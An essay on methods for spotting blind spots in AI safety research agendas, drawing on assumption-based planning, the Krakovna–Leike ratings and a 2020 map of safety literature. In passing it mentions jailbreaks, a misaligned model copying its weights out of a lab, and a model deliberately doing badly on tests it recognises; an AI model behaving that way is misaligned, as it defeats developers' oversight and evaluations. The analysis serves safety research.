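# Methods for finding what AI safety research agendas miss because of their assumptions about AI

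## What is a paradigm-dependent blind spot, and what would count as catching one early?

AI safety studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of this work follows research agendas, which set out safety problems and a plan for working on them. Laboratories, university groups and funders publish agendas, and these steer money and careers towards some problems and away from others.

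Every agenda has to assume something about how future AI systems will work. Researchers usually expect more powerful versions of the systems they have, which is reasonable. But if future systems turn out differently, the agenda may miss a problem without anyone having decided to leave it out.

People have proposed several methods for finding such omissions before they lead to an accident. Planners can write down an agenda's assumptions and ask which might fail. They can chart which problems a whole field covers, or test a safety method on paper against another kind of AI. Some groups hold premortems, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. Others appoint critics, or fund research that most of the field thinks is misguided. These exercises clearly get people talking, but it is much less certain that they find problems experts would otherwise have missed. Judging this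 requires being clear about what an omission is and what would count as finding one early.

### How a picture of AI shapes an agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five problems using an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It cannot ask a human about every object before throwing it away, so it has to guess from a few answers. While learning, it might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, and what it learns in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. For concreteness, the paper concentrates on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error for a numerical reward, and supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples. It notes that some of the problems only make sense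 for reinforcement learning.

An AI paradigm is a dominant combination of a kind of system, such as an agent or a chatbot, and the techniques used to build it. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction between artefacts and techniques, and observes that researchers often analyse a safety issue under only one paradigm. Its example is research on interruptibility, or whether people can stop a system, in reinforcement learning.

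Google DeepMind's safety agenda shows how a paradigm shapes research priorities. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that developers will keep improving AI by scaling up computation and data, by using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and by finding more efficient algorithms. If systems learn, somebody must be able to tell their good actions from their bad ones. Future systems may outdo their human judges, so the agenda gives a central place to amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge what other AI systems do. Because these judgements are resource-intensive and cover only the situations that come up in training, the agenda also includes training that seeks out situations in which the system fails, and lightweight monitors that pass only suspicious cases on for full review. Most of this work would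 lose its purpose if AI systems did not learn. Shah and colleagues write that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm displaced the present one.

### Blind spots, known gaps and wrong priorities

A paradigm-dependent blind spot is a safety problem that an agenda leaves out because the problem does not arise, or is hard to describe, within the AI paradigm the agenda assumes.

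The 2016 agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", appears to have had a paradigm-dependent blind spot. It described systems that only give recommendations to people, such as speech systems, as having relatively limited potential to cause harm. By 2025, misuse was one of the two risks Shah and colleagues concentrated on. In misuse, a user asks a model for help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and users look for wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. This problem is hard even to state for the 2016 agenda's cleaning robot, because the robot has a set objective, takes no typed requests from strangers, and knows nothing that a criminal would want to learn.

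The example is imperfect because Amodei and colleagues knowingly set deliberate misuse aside. They restricted themselves to accidents and named security and military uses of AI as separate concerns. But their agenda lacked the more specific problem of a system that does harm through what it tells people and whose safety training a user can get around through conversation. They did warn that their two sorts of system were not the only possible paradigms, and they expected similar issues to arise in others, but that expectation doesn't cover the new problems another paradigm might bring.

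A known gap is a problem that researchers recognise but have chosen not to work on or cannot yet work on. One example from the 2025 agenda is goal drift, the risk that a model might reason so powerfully after training that it forms new concepts and its goals shift with them, which could undo what training achieved. Shah and colleagues say their approach does not directly address this risk and explain why. They thought this kind of reasoning was much too weak in 2025 to cause such a shift, citing among other evidence a benchmark of puzzles designed to be easy for humans and hard for AI systems. They also ask others to keep watching this ability, and anyone can later check whether their reasons still hold. An auditor who reported goal drift as a discovery would only be repeating what is already in the agenda.

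An agenda can also contain a problem and give it the wrong weight. Oversight was one of five problems in 2016, and the paper's stated difficulty was cost: people cannot check the robot's every decision. In the 2025 agenda much of the plan against misaligned systems depends on oversight, and the difficulty now includes judges who understand less than the system they are judging. If the later weighting is right, the earlier one was too low. Still, the problem was on the list, and a researcher who thought it more important could have argued for it in terms that everyone understood. (The case shades into a blind spot at the edge, since a judge who is out of his depth is in a different position from a judge who is short of time.)

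More money or time may close a known gap, and argument may correct a misplaced priority. But neither resources nor argument can help with a blind spot until somebody has thought of the problem.

### The horse and the automobile

Jon Gauthier, a computer scientist, gave an early and clear statement of the worry in 2018, after a workshop on AI safety organised by the funder Open Philanthropy. Many researchers working on the safety of systems somewhat more advanced than those of the day believed that their technical solutions would also help with far more powerful AI. Gauthier pointed out that this holds only if engineers build and use the later systems in much the same way, and he gave a historical case in which the equivalent assumption failed.

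New York in the 1890s had more than a hundred thousand horses. Their manure turned to dust in dry weather and ran through the streets in wet weather, and the flies it attracted helped spread typhoid. Working horses seldom lasted three years, and owners often left the carcasses where they fell. A planner at the time could restrict horses, which would have stalled the city's growth, or find better ways to deal with the waste. Gauthier says he would have chosen to work on the waste. People made progress on it by sweeping paths for pedestrians, turning carcasses into glue and fertiliser, and carting manure to designated blocks. Then electric trolleys and motor vehicles replaced the horses, which ended the problem independently of the sanitation work.

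Gauthier argued that the AI problems that look pressing now may be irrelevant by the time dangerous systems exist, as manure was irrelevant to a city of cars. Even if a problem persists, its current solution may depend on current technology. Runaway horses injured pedestrians, and so do cars, but the measures that save lives today, such as airbags and stop lights, were not developed from ways of handling horses. So if a foundational assumption might fail, a safety question has to stay relevant, and a solution has to work, whether or not the assumption holds. Gauthier listed nine such assumptions in the machine learning of his day, including the practice of training a system before deploying it.

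Gauthier's example contains a third case, which matters more for blind spots than the two he drew out. Cars brought exhaust fumes and made drunk drivers far more dangerous than drunk cabmen had been. Nobody in the age of the horse listed these as transport problems, and Gauthier thought that technologists of the time could not have foreseen them. If he is right and AI is similar, the search for blind spots is hopeless and the money would do more good elsewhere.

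His own examples suggest that he overstated it. Cities already had drunk cabmen, so a planner could have foreseen drunk motorists just by imagining the same men driving something heavier and faster. Exhaust was harder to foresee, because it comes from the engine and can't be inferred from horses. But petrol cars already existed in the 1890s, and anyone standing behind one could smell the exhaust, so a transport planner may well have missed something that engine builders knew.

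Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, made a similar reply in a public discussion of Gauthier's argument. He suggested that people in the horse era could have imagined extremely fast horses and worked out what they would require, such as highways closed to pedestrians. This technique is good for problems that grow with speed, but it changes one property of the old technology and keeps the rest, so the imagined horse still eats oats and leaves manure. The same discussion included an example of the opposite error. Someone thinking about high speeds might also have worried about their effect on the human body, but that turned out not to be a problem.

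Several people who commented on Gauthier's draft thought that safety research might transfer from one paradigm to the next. He agreed about its most philosophical parts but doubted it for the technical work. The two agendas give the commenters some support, since oversight and systems that meet situations unlike their training both remained concerns when the focus moved from imaginary robots to language models. But this shows only that the problem statements carried over. Comparing two documents by different authors cannot settle whether particular solutions do too.

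Another reply is that paradigms can change, but this one is unlikely to. If general AI can be built in many ways, the approach with the most money and effort behind it will probably succeed first. Shah and colleagues argue that the current paradigm has a head start in expertise and capital, that investors have less reason to look elsewhere as long as it keeps delivering, and that there is little evidence of a mature alternative. Their argument mainly covers the years up to 2030, and it is fairly strong over such a short period.

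It offers less protection against blind spots than it seems to. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm so broadly that their examples include both large language models and the game-playing systems of 2016, which combined reinforcement learning with search. By that definition, the paradigm did not change between the cleaning robot and the chatbot. Jailbreaks still became a problem because the kind of system changed, even though many of the underlying techniques stayed the same. An agenda can therefore be right about where investment will go and still miss a problem.

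### Unconceived alternatives

The claim that the current paradigm has no mature rival is partly an inference by elimination, so it is only as good as the list of rivals considered. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported and that their successors came to accept. For example, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, notes that the evidence that convinced Aristotelians also supported the mechanics of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet conceived. This pattern matters for confidence in current theories because it concerns scientists as well as their theories. Modern theories may predict far better than the old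 ones did, but it is harder to believe that modern scientists are better at thinking of all the possibilities than their most imaginative predecessors were.

Critics reply that the failures of individual scientists are not failures of science. Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith raised this objection first, and Ruhmkorff (2011) builds on it in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Stanford's detailed cases come from three scientists who studied heredity within a span of about 25 years. Darwin, for instance, never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because of a common cause, the genetic material. But other scientists soon thought of what each of the three had missed, and today's scientific communities are much larger. Ruhmkorff adds that Stanford looked only at theories that science later discarded, where one would expect to find an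 overlooked successor. He also argues that even if people are bad at thinking of alternatives, it doesn't follow that there are probably always alternatives they have missed.

Stanford answered that larger communities have also become more conservative, because scientists now depend on their peers' approval for salaries and grants. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious studies of conventional treatments above studies of unorthodox ones with equally strong evidence. He also cites models by Kevin Zollman in which faster communication makes a community agree sooner but also raises the chance that it settles on a mistaken view. A community's size is therefore weak evidence that it has missed little. Even if Stanford is right, this is only a reason to expect omissions in general, and a funder could not use it to identify which agenda has one or what it is.

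### What counts as a catch

An omission counts as caught early if somebody described it in a dated record before it became evident, precisely enough that someone could have acted on it. The date matters because after a failure, many people recall having worried about something similar. Precision matters because a vague prediction can fit whatever happens. Suppose a critic had written in 2016 that language systems would bring new risks. That would have been correct but too vague to be of much use. If the critic had written that users would reword a forbidden request until a system trained to refuse it complied, researchers could have begun testing for this as soon as such systems existed.

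Judging whether a method caught a blind spot early also requires knowing what experts thought at the time. If most of them already expected the problem, the method added nothing, even if its record looks impressive in hindsight. The relevant experts may work in a neighbouring field. Computer security has long dealt with people who craft inputs to make a system misbehave, so jailbreaks may have surprised security engineers less than they surprised people thinking about robots. When a problem missing from one agenda is common knowledge in a neighbouring field, researchers can find it by asking people who work there.

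The last requirement is a count of false alarms, meaning predicted problems that did not arise even though the stated conditions were met. The fear about speed and the human body qualifies, because people did come to travel at those speeds. Goal drift does not qualify just because nobody has seen it yet. The question stays open until models can reason in the way the warning describes. False alarms matter because, as Shah and colleagues observe, research on future risks may produce safety measures that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues defer some risks for that reason.

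This is why a longer list of possible problems is no evidence that a method works. A list with no limit on its length would eventually include every problem and be useless. In a hypothetical case, one group writes down 200 warnings and another writes down 12, and the stated conditions for all of them come about. Six of the 200 problems arise, and four of the 12. If all ten meet the other requirements, the long list has more catches, but it also has 194 false alarms, while the short one has eight. A funder who pays for one month of research on each warning pays for about 33 months of work per catch on the long list and three on the short one.

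Lower confidence is not enough either. After a premortem, a planner's confidence that her agenda covers the important problems might drop from 90 to 60 per cent. She may be better calibrated, and she may sensibly keep some money in reserve, but she has not named a problem that anyone could study. Such drops would be evidence about the method only if they were larger for agendas that later proved to have omissions than for agendas that did not. To test this, someone would have to record the estimates beforehand and wait to see which agendas did.

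## How can the assumptions behind an agenda be found and ranked?

A paradigm-dependent blind spot comes from something an agenda takes for granted, so one way to look for blind spots is to list the agenda's assumptions and ask what would follow if each proved false. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a procedure for this, which RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends into a likely future. This was reasonable while the Soviet Union was a predictable rival, but after the Soviet collapse no single future looked very likely. RAND's planners therefore began with what an organisation's existing plans depend on, which the organisation can find out without predicting the future.

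### The five steps

The procedure starts with a list of assumptions, which are claims about the future that an organisation's plans depend on. Dewar and colleagues count an assumption as important if its opposite would force significant changes to the plans. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls such an assumption load-bearing and explains the method with the example of a quiet Friday dinner date on a restaurant's patio. The plan assumes that both people are free, the restaurant has a table outside, the weather will be good and the car will start.

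The planner then picks out assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, because these are the most likely to produce bad surprises. Any dinner for two depends on the second person turning up, but that assumption is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday. To judge vulnerability, planners using the 1993 report's method list events that would be a change from today, could plausibly happen within the planning period, and would affect the plan. The length of the period matters a great deal, because an assumption that is safe over the next three years can be vulnerable over the next twenty.

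For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planner sets signposts, which are events or thresholds that indicate the assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain on Friday morning. The planner also looks for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, such as taking an unreliable car to the garage, and for hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as joining a motoring club that rescues stranded drivers. Dewar finds that people think of shaping actions more easily. Hedging is harder because the planner has to treat a possible failure as certain and plan again from there. Dewar and colleagues recommend imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed and working out what the planner would wish they had done.

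This last step is the most likely to reveal a research agenda's blind spots. Listing and ranking assumptions only shows where the agenda is vulnerable. To find a new safety problem, somebody has to suppose that an assumption has failed and describe the resulting world in enough detail to see what could go wrong.

Dewar and colleagues found the method more useful on mature plans than on tentative ones or on plans that ignore limits on resources, because assumptions show up in the trade-offs that planners make. An agenda that lists twenty important problems without ranking them gives an auditor few trade-offs to examine. If a laboratory spends most of its money on one of them, the auditor can ask what the future would have to be like for that to be the right choice.

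### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Organisations rarely write down all their important assumptions, so RAND's analysts looked for them in documents, through interviews and by watching how the organisation worked. Even a plan that lists its assumptions depends on others that aren't on the list. In the dinner example, the planner may never have thought about whether the guest eats seafood, although the restaurant serves little else.

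Dewar describes four ways to find such assumptions with the method. The most direct is to search the plan itself. Most of the assumptions found this way will be trivial, such as that the sun will rise, so the main task is to pick out the few that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

Another method is to show the list to an outsider and explain that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. This invites the outsider to add any that seem obvious but are missing, and Dewar says that some of the most critical assumptions are found this way. It also takes little of the outsider's time, since they need to read only a page or two, without sitting through the original planning. An AI laboratory could send such a page to a security engineer or a robotics researcher.

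Plans also create new assumptions. Dewar imagines a manufacturer that responds to a competitor by rebuilding its factory in an unusual way. The company now depends on deliveries of new equipment and perhaps on interest rates staying stable for three years, neither of which appeared in its original market study. Similarly, when an AI safety laboratory makes up for a shortage of human judges by using AI systems to help judge other AI systems, it now assumes that the helpers will not make the same mistakes as the systems they are judging.

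Finally, an organisation that succeeds with a stated assumption can stop mentioning it because everyone agrees, and then keep relying on it out of habit. Dewar therefore recommends reviewing the assumptions of plans that are going well.

### The ratings of 2018

AI safety researchers have tried a simple version of the ranking step. AI agendas seldom have a section on assumptions, but Gauthier's argument about horses and cars came with a list of nine features of machine learning that might not last. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed the list with her colleague Jan Leike at a conference in London. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* (Krakovna, 2018) reports that they scored each assumption from 1 to 10 on how far safety work relied on it, and again on how likely it was to hold for general AI. These are close to RAND's two criteria, except that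 the second is reversed, so a low score means the assumption is vulnerable. Krakovna described the scores as quick intuitive judgements.

Gauthier put reinforcement learning and Markov decision processes in one item, but Krakovna numbers them separately, which makes ten assumptions. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent acting in steps, where the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The table gives Krakovna's account of the ratings beside a rough judgement of how well each assumption has held up for the language models of late 2026 and the agents developers build from them.

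| Assumption | View in 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a system, then deploy it | Useful for early work, easy to move beyond | Mostly held |
| Systems learn by reinforcement learning | Strong reliance, very likely to hold | Partly held: models learn from text first |
| A Markov decision process describes the task | Useful for early work, easy to move beyond | Partly held: agents often see only part of the situation |
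| Data come from a source that does not change | Useful for early work, easy to move beyond | Weakened: users adapt to the models |
| Agents choose from separate, countable actions | Strong reliance, less likely to hold | Held: models choose text tokens |
| Designers specify in advance what actions do | Meaning uncertain | Broken for agents that write and run programs |
| Systems learn by small adjustments that reduce error | Much safety work does not depend on it | Held |
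| Models have a fixed set of adjustable numbers | Much safety work does not depend on it | Held |
| Systems optimise separate tasks or objectives | Krakovna and Leike read it differently | Weakened: one model takes on many tasks |
| Probabilistic inference is the right framework | Alternative unclear | No clear test |

Eight years is too short to judge Gauthier's forecast that most of these assumptions would become obsolete within decades, but we can already check whether the ratings drew attention to the right ones.

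Krakovna and Leike relied strongly on only one assumption that they did not strongly expect to hold, which was that actions are discrete. A chess program has discrete actions because it picks one legal move from a list, whereas a robot arm can move by any amount. Language models also have discrete actions, since at each step they pick a token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. The assumption that looked weakest in 2018 therefore describes the most important systems of 2026 rather well.

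This was not strictly a false alarm, because Krakovna did not predict a particular safety problem. Any problem depended on the assumption failing, and it has held. She also doubted that its failure would matter much, because she expected engineers to find good ways of dividing continuous actions into discrete ones. But a funder who had used the ratings to choose one topic would have chosen badly, and might have paid for safety methods for continuous movement while the field moved towards text.

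The assumption about the effects of actions would have been better split into two claims, one about individual outputs and one about what sequences of outputs can do. Krakovna and Leike could not usefully score it because they were unsure what Gauthier meant. They took it to mean that an agent has a fixed set of actions and cannot invent new ones. A language model still satisfies this if each token counts as an action. But if the model has access to a computer, a string of tokens can be a program that nobody has seen before, and the model's designers have not specified what that program will do. Shah and colleagues point out that tools bring new risks in this way. For example, a misaligned model could copy its own weights, the numbers that make it up, out of the laboratory more easily if it could scan the network.

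An audience member added an eleventh assumption, that an agent is separate from its environment. Krakovna thought that safety work relied heavily on this assumption and that it was moderately likely to hold. Neither Gauthier nor the two raters had included it, so it is a good example of why Dewar advises showing the list to other people.

### The change that was not on the list

None of these assumptions concerned where a system's knowledge comes from. Modern language models get much of theirs by learning to predict text that people wrote, and are trained by reinforcement only later. This change mattered greatly for safety because it gave AI systems information that criminals might want and let anyone make requests of them in ordinary language. Like petrol cars in the 1890s, the new technology already existed. OpenAI and Google had both published language models trained to predict text by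 the time Krakovna's account appeared, and Gauthier himself worked on language as well as machine learning.

An auditor could have got close to this alternative by reversing the listed assumption about reinforcement learning. The reversed assumption is "future systems will not learn mainly from reward", which raises the obvious question of what they will learn from. Krakovna and Leike had little reason to ask, because they defined reinforcement learning broadly and would have been very surprised if general AI did not fit the definition. Reversing the assumption also doesn't answer the question, because the new sentence is equally true of a system that copies human text, one whose rules engineers write by hand, and one that works in a way nobody has thought of. People can use assumption-based planning to find where to look for an unconceived alternative, but they still have to think of the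 alternative themselves.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an agenda by Leike and colleagues published the same month, shows a different sort of omission. It proposed training a system on a reward learned from people, and stated two assumptions on which this rested. The first was that a machine could learn what people intend. The paper argued that most humans manage this, and that machine learning had already coped with fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. This assumption is load-bearing, but it is not among Gauthier's nine, because he was listing the technical features of current systems, while Leike and colleagues were asking what had to be true for their method to work. An auditor needs both kinds of list. Learning from text, which is missing from Gauthier's list, has arguably strengthened the assumption about intentions, since human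 writing is full of evidence about what people want.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

Shah and colleagues did much of an auditor's first step themselves by stating five of their assumptions. They assume that the current paradigm will continue, that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability, that the arrival date of very capable systems is uncertain and could be as early as 2030, and that AI may speed up its own development by automating research. Their fifth assumption is that progress will be roughly continuous, meaning that AI will not make a large jump in general ability when the computing power and research behind it have grown only gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time.

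The five assumptions differ in what happens if they are wrong. If AI stopped at human ability, DeepMind would have spent money on supervising superhuman systems that never came, but the mistake would be safe. The same is true if powerful AI arrives late or automated research never takes off. A failure of continuity would be dangerous, because the plan is to test safety methods on each generation of systems and correct them before the next. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI jumped in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem. Anyone applying the RAND ranking to a safety agenda should therefore also consider whether the failure of an assumption would make the world safer or more dangerous than the plan assumes.

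An agenda may assume that AI will keep developing within the current paradigm. If progress within that paradigm slows greatly before AI becomes very dangerous, much of the agenda's research will lose its relevance, but much of the risk will also go away. If another paradigm replaces it, the researchers would have to rethink their approach fundamentally. An auditor should record these two cases separately, because the same assumption can fail harmlessly in one and dangerously in the other.

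How vulnerable the assumption is depends on how much it covers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), the host asked Albanie, one of Shah's co-authors, whether abandoning transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, would violate the assumption. Albanie said it would not, because he and his colleagues were thinking mainly about the inputs to AI development. He saw transformers as a natural continuation of an earlier type of network, and thought further steps in that direction would plausibly fit the assumption too.

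A broad definition makes the assumption more likely to be true but less useful for predicting what might go wrong. Almost any system that learns from large amounts of data using a lot of computation would satisfy it, including some for which DeepMind's safety methods might be useless. Jessica Taylor's talk on an earlier agenda, Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, had the same problem. Her first assumption was that future AI would probably look like more powerful versions of present systems, which doesn't specify which features of present systems must remain. It would be more useful to write an assumption for each safety method, naming the features that the method needs.

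DeepMind's paper contains at least one assumption of this more useful kind, but it is not among the five core assumptions the paper lists. In discussing misuse, Shah and colleagues say that their approach relies on dangerous abilities arising in frontier models that a few central developers produce. They add that this may not last, and that dangerous abilities might instead come from several components working together, each easy to reproduce. A developer could then no longer block access by protecting one component, because a criminal could rebuild it without the protection. An auditor who read only the list would miss this assumption. RAND's analysts searched whole documents to avoid such omissions.

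### One assumption through all five steps

Gauthier's first assumption was that developers train a system and then deploy it. Pre-release testing depends on a slightly stronger assumption, that the system people use behaves much like the one the developer tested. If a model keeps learning after release, even a sound test's results could go out of date.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) notes that major developers base their safety plans on evaluations of whether a model can help with dangerous activities such as hacking, and that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. Shah and colleagues would let a developer argue that a model is safe because evaluations show that it lacks the ability to cause severe harm. That argument fails if the model can acquire the ability a month later. The monitoring and access controls in the same agenda depend much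 less on the model's abilities staying the same after testing, because they continue to operate while people use the model.

This helps to explain why Krakovna and Leike were relaxed about it in 2018. They thought the division between training and testing was useful for developing safety methods and would not be hard to go beyond. That may be right about methods for training a system, but the same reasoning does not apply to a certificate of safety, which refers to one version of a system on one date.

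The next step is to ask what could make the assumption fail within the planning period. The clearest case is continual learning, in which a system updates its weights as people use it. In 2025 Shah and colleagues did not expect AI systems to edit their own weights in the foreseeable future, and deferred the risks. But a model with fixed weights can also change. Some chatbots keep notes about their users between conversations, and any language model can pick up a task from examples in the text it is given. Learning from examples in this way creates the risk of goal drift, and Shah and colleagues note that, with enough computation, it could also drastically change what a model can do.

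Besides the puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI, they gave two reasons for thinking such learning was still too weak to cause goal drift. An earlier forecast had identified learning how to learn as a skill in which AI would lag behind humans for a long time, and current networks gave up some capacity for long chains of reasoning in order to train quickly. The benchmark is now much weaker evidence. AI systems solve most of the original puzzles, and the benchmark's makers have released harder versions, the third made of interactive games. Solving puzzles is still a long way from acquiring new goals, and the other two reasons may stand. But the researchers asked people to watch this ability, and its progress since then is a reason to reopen the question.

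The benchmark gave early warning, but nobody had said in advance what score should prompt a change of plan, as a good signpost requires. Dewar and colleagues say the main difficulty with signposts is making them unambiguous and proof against deliberate deception. A developer could set a clearer signpost by repeating its release tests on copies of a model that have been in use for a month.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fresh copy succeeds at 4 of 100 dangerous tasks and a used copy at 11 of another 100. If the tasks are independent, the difference of 7 percentage points has a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96/100 + 0.11 × 0.89/100), or about 3.7 points. The difference is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. With 400 tasks for each copy and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The developer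 should therefore fix the number of tasks along with the threshold. A test like this could still mislead if the model recognised it and deliberately did badly.

Shaping actions would keep the assumption true. The developer could hold the weights fixed between releases, limit what the model may store, or clear its notes regularly. But users may want an assistant that remembers them and improves at their work, and a competitor may offer one. This is a reason to treat the assumption as vulnerable even if a cautious laboratory does not intend to break it.

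To find hedges, the planner imagines that the assumption has already failed. In this case, thousands of companies each have an assistant that has learned from the company's own staff, and no two assistants are quite alike. The developer cannot spend a month testing each one, so it would want tests quick enough to repeat often, a record of what each copy had learned, and a way to restore an earlier version. Researchers can start on all of these before any such product exists. The exercise also reveals a problem that barely arises for a model that stays the same: someone might teach an assistant bad habits gradually, through instructions that each look harmless. Computer security researchers already know of related attacks, so this is not a new discovery, but it is specific enough that the people who wrote an agenda could say whether they had considered it.

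### Does the method find what planners miss?

Dewar describes two cases from his own practice. In late 2000 his team noticed that a manufacturing company's plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had got very far. In 1987 the team found that proposed Army doctrine relied on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The Army changed the doctrine to address this, and the assumption then held. Dewar says a typical application turns up at least one or two such assumptions.

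These cases suggest that the method can usefully surprise an organisation's own planners, but neither shows that it works better than expert opinion. By late 2000, technology shares had been falling for months, and many people outside the company were worried about a downturn. We cannot tell from the weapons case whether the method helps planners foresee trouble, because no trouble came. Both cases are also successes that the method's inventor chose to report. Dewar acknowledges that prevented surprises are hard to measure, and he discusses the method's weaknesses as well as its strengths in his opening chapter.

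In their 1993 report, Dewar and colleagues say more bluntly that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following a plan over time can't prove it either without a rival plan for comparison. They propose asking instead whether planners find the method useful, and they call it a success by that standard. But planners might find a method useful because it led to a good discussion, so this standard can't show whether the method finds omissions.

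Intelligence agencies use a similar method, the key assumptions check, in which analysts write down the premises of a judgement and challenge each one. It is one of a group of procedures called structured analytic techniques. In 2016 Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce of RAND reported that American agencies did not systematically evaluate these techniques. In a small pilot review, they found that publications that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. This is mildly encouraging, but more careful analysts may have been more willing to use the techniques, and considering a wider range of outcomes does not necessarily mean finding one that had been missed.

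Welton Chang and colleagues argued in 2018 that nobody knew how well such techniques reduced error. A procedure that reduces analysts' overconfidence may make them underconfident, and agencies were not measuring whether it did. The same could easily happen to a laboratory that spends a day listing all its agenda's assumptions. Neither group reported a controlled test of how many overlooked assumptions a key assumptions check reveals.

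Such a test would not be very difficult to set up. Several teams could receive the same research agenda. Half would use the five steps, and the rest would spend the same number of hours criticising it however they liked. The hours must be equal because people who spend a day looking for problems will find some with any method. The organisers would seal the answers and wait to see which assumptions failed, which could take years. In the meantime, they could ask the agenda's authors which answers were new to them, though that would measure only what the authors had missed, not what the field had.

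## What do maps of the research field show about gaps and shared failures?

One agenda may leave out a problem that is another group's main subject, so finding what the whole field has missed requires a map of the field. Researchers have made two kinds of map. For one, they pair types of AI with safety problems to find combinations that nobody has studied. For the other, they pair safety methods with the conditions under which each would fail, to find conditions that would defeat many methods at once.

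### Kinds of AI and safety problems

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built their map on the distinction between kinds of AI system, which they call artefacts, and the techniques used to build them. A safety problem can depend on either. A classifier, which sorts things into categories, is much harder to interpret if it is a deep neural network than if it is a simple decision tree. A car that assists its driver raises different worries from one that replaces the driver, even if both recognise objects with the same software. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some accidents happened because people mistook a car that could only assist them for one that could drive itself.

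They divided techniques into 14 categories, using keywords from earlier studies of the AI literature. To classify the artefacts, researchers from several disciplines each listed kinds of system, then revised their lists in rounds until they agreed on ten. These include agents, chatbots, swarms of drones, and "extenders" such as a memory aid for people with dementia. They also collected safety terms from surveys, blogs and events, and clustered them into 22 groups of problems.

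The study used AI Topics, an archive run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to see which combinations of AI type and safety problem had been studied. The archive provided about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017, of which about 11,000 were research papers and most of the rest came from the media. A search for more than 100 safety terms left about 1,500 research papers. The map uses papers from 2010 to 2018. Each cell pairs a type of AI with a safety problem, and a paper counts towards the cell if it mentions both.

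Hernández-Orallo and colleagues estimate that safety research runs about five years behind AI research. They conclude that it reacts to whatever is already dominant, whereas engineers in other fields more often consider safety from the outset. For example, knowledge representation, in which engineers write down facts and rules for a system to reason with, peaked in AI research in the mid-1980s but in safety papers only in the early 1990s. Agents became prominent in the late 1990s and peaked in safety papers in the early 2000s.

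The evidence for a five-year lag is thin. The 1,500 papers span 48 years, an average of about 31 a year and probably far fewer in the early years, so a handful of papers could move a peak. Two of the four peaks also overlap, because expert systems relied on knowledge representation. But if the lag is real, a map based on counts of published safety papers will show which kinds of AI interested people some years ago, and the newest kind will look neglected partly because researchers have had little time to publish on it.

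The empty cells need to be interpreted just as carefully. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found no link between reinforcement learning and safe exploration, the problem of a system doing damage while it tries things out. This surprised them, and they called for more work on it, but they warned that their archive might not cover the places where such research appears. The warning was justified, since safe exploration was one of the five problems in the 2016 cleaning-robot agenda, which concentrated on reinforcement learning. The group's earlier survey, *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019), also cites work on safe exploration from 2014 and 2016.

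Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say much less about the risks of matching keywords. Their map groups "distributional shift", a term from machine learning, with "belief revision", a term from knowledge representation, because both concern a system coping with a new situation. The group turned out to be linked largely with knowledge representation, and they suspect that the term "belief revision" is the reason. A paper can also mention two terms without studying them together, so a filled cell in the map doesn't prove that anyone has worked on the combination.

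Many cells would be empty in any case. Crossing 14 techniques with 22 problems gives 308 cells, and adding the ten artefacts as a third dimension gives 3,080. If each of the 1,500 safety papers fell into a different cell, more than half the cells would still be empty. Some combinations also make little sense. The map doesn't show which empty cells contain real problems, so an auditor would have to examine each one.

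The cleaning robot example left no room for jailbreaks. The 2020 map is a real improvement because it has a row for chatbots and columns for malicious use and adversarial attacks, so anyone working through the chatbot row would have had to ask how a person might misuse or attack a chatbot. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did not discuss that combination. They came closest when they noticed that the literature linked the problem of confining a system mainly to optimisers, digital organisms and search systems, and suggested that chatbots and other systems might also learn to go beyond their constraints. The suggestion dates from 2020 and points in a useful direction, but they didn't describe how a chatbot would do this or what anyone should test, so it is too vague to count as a catch.

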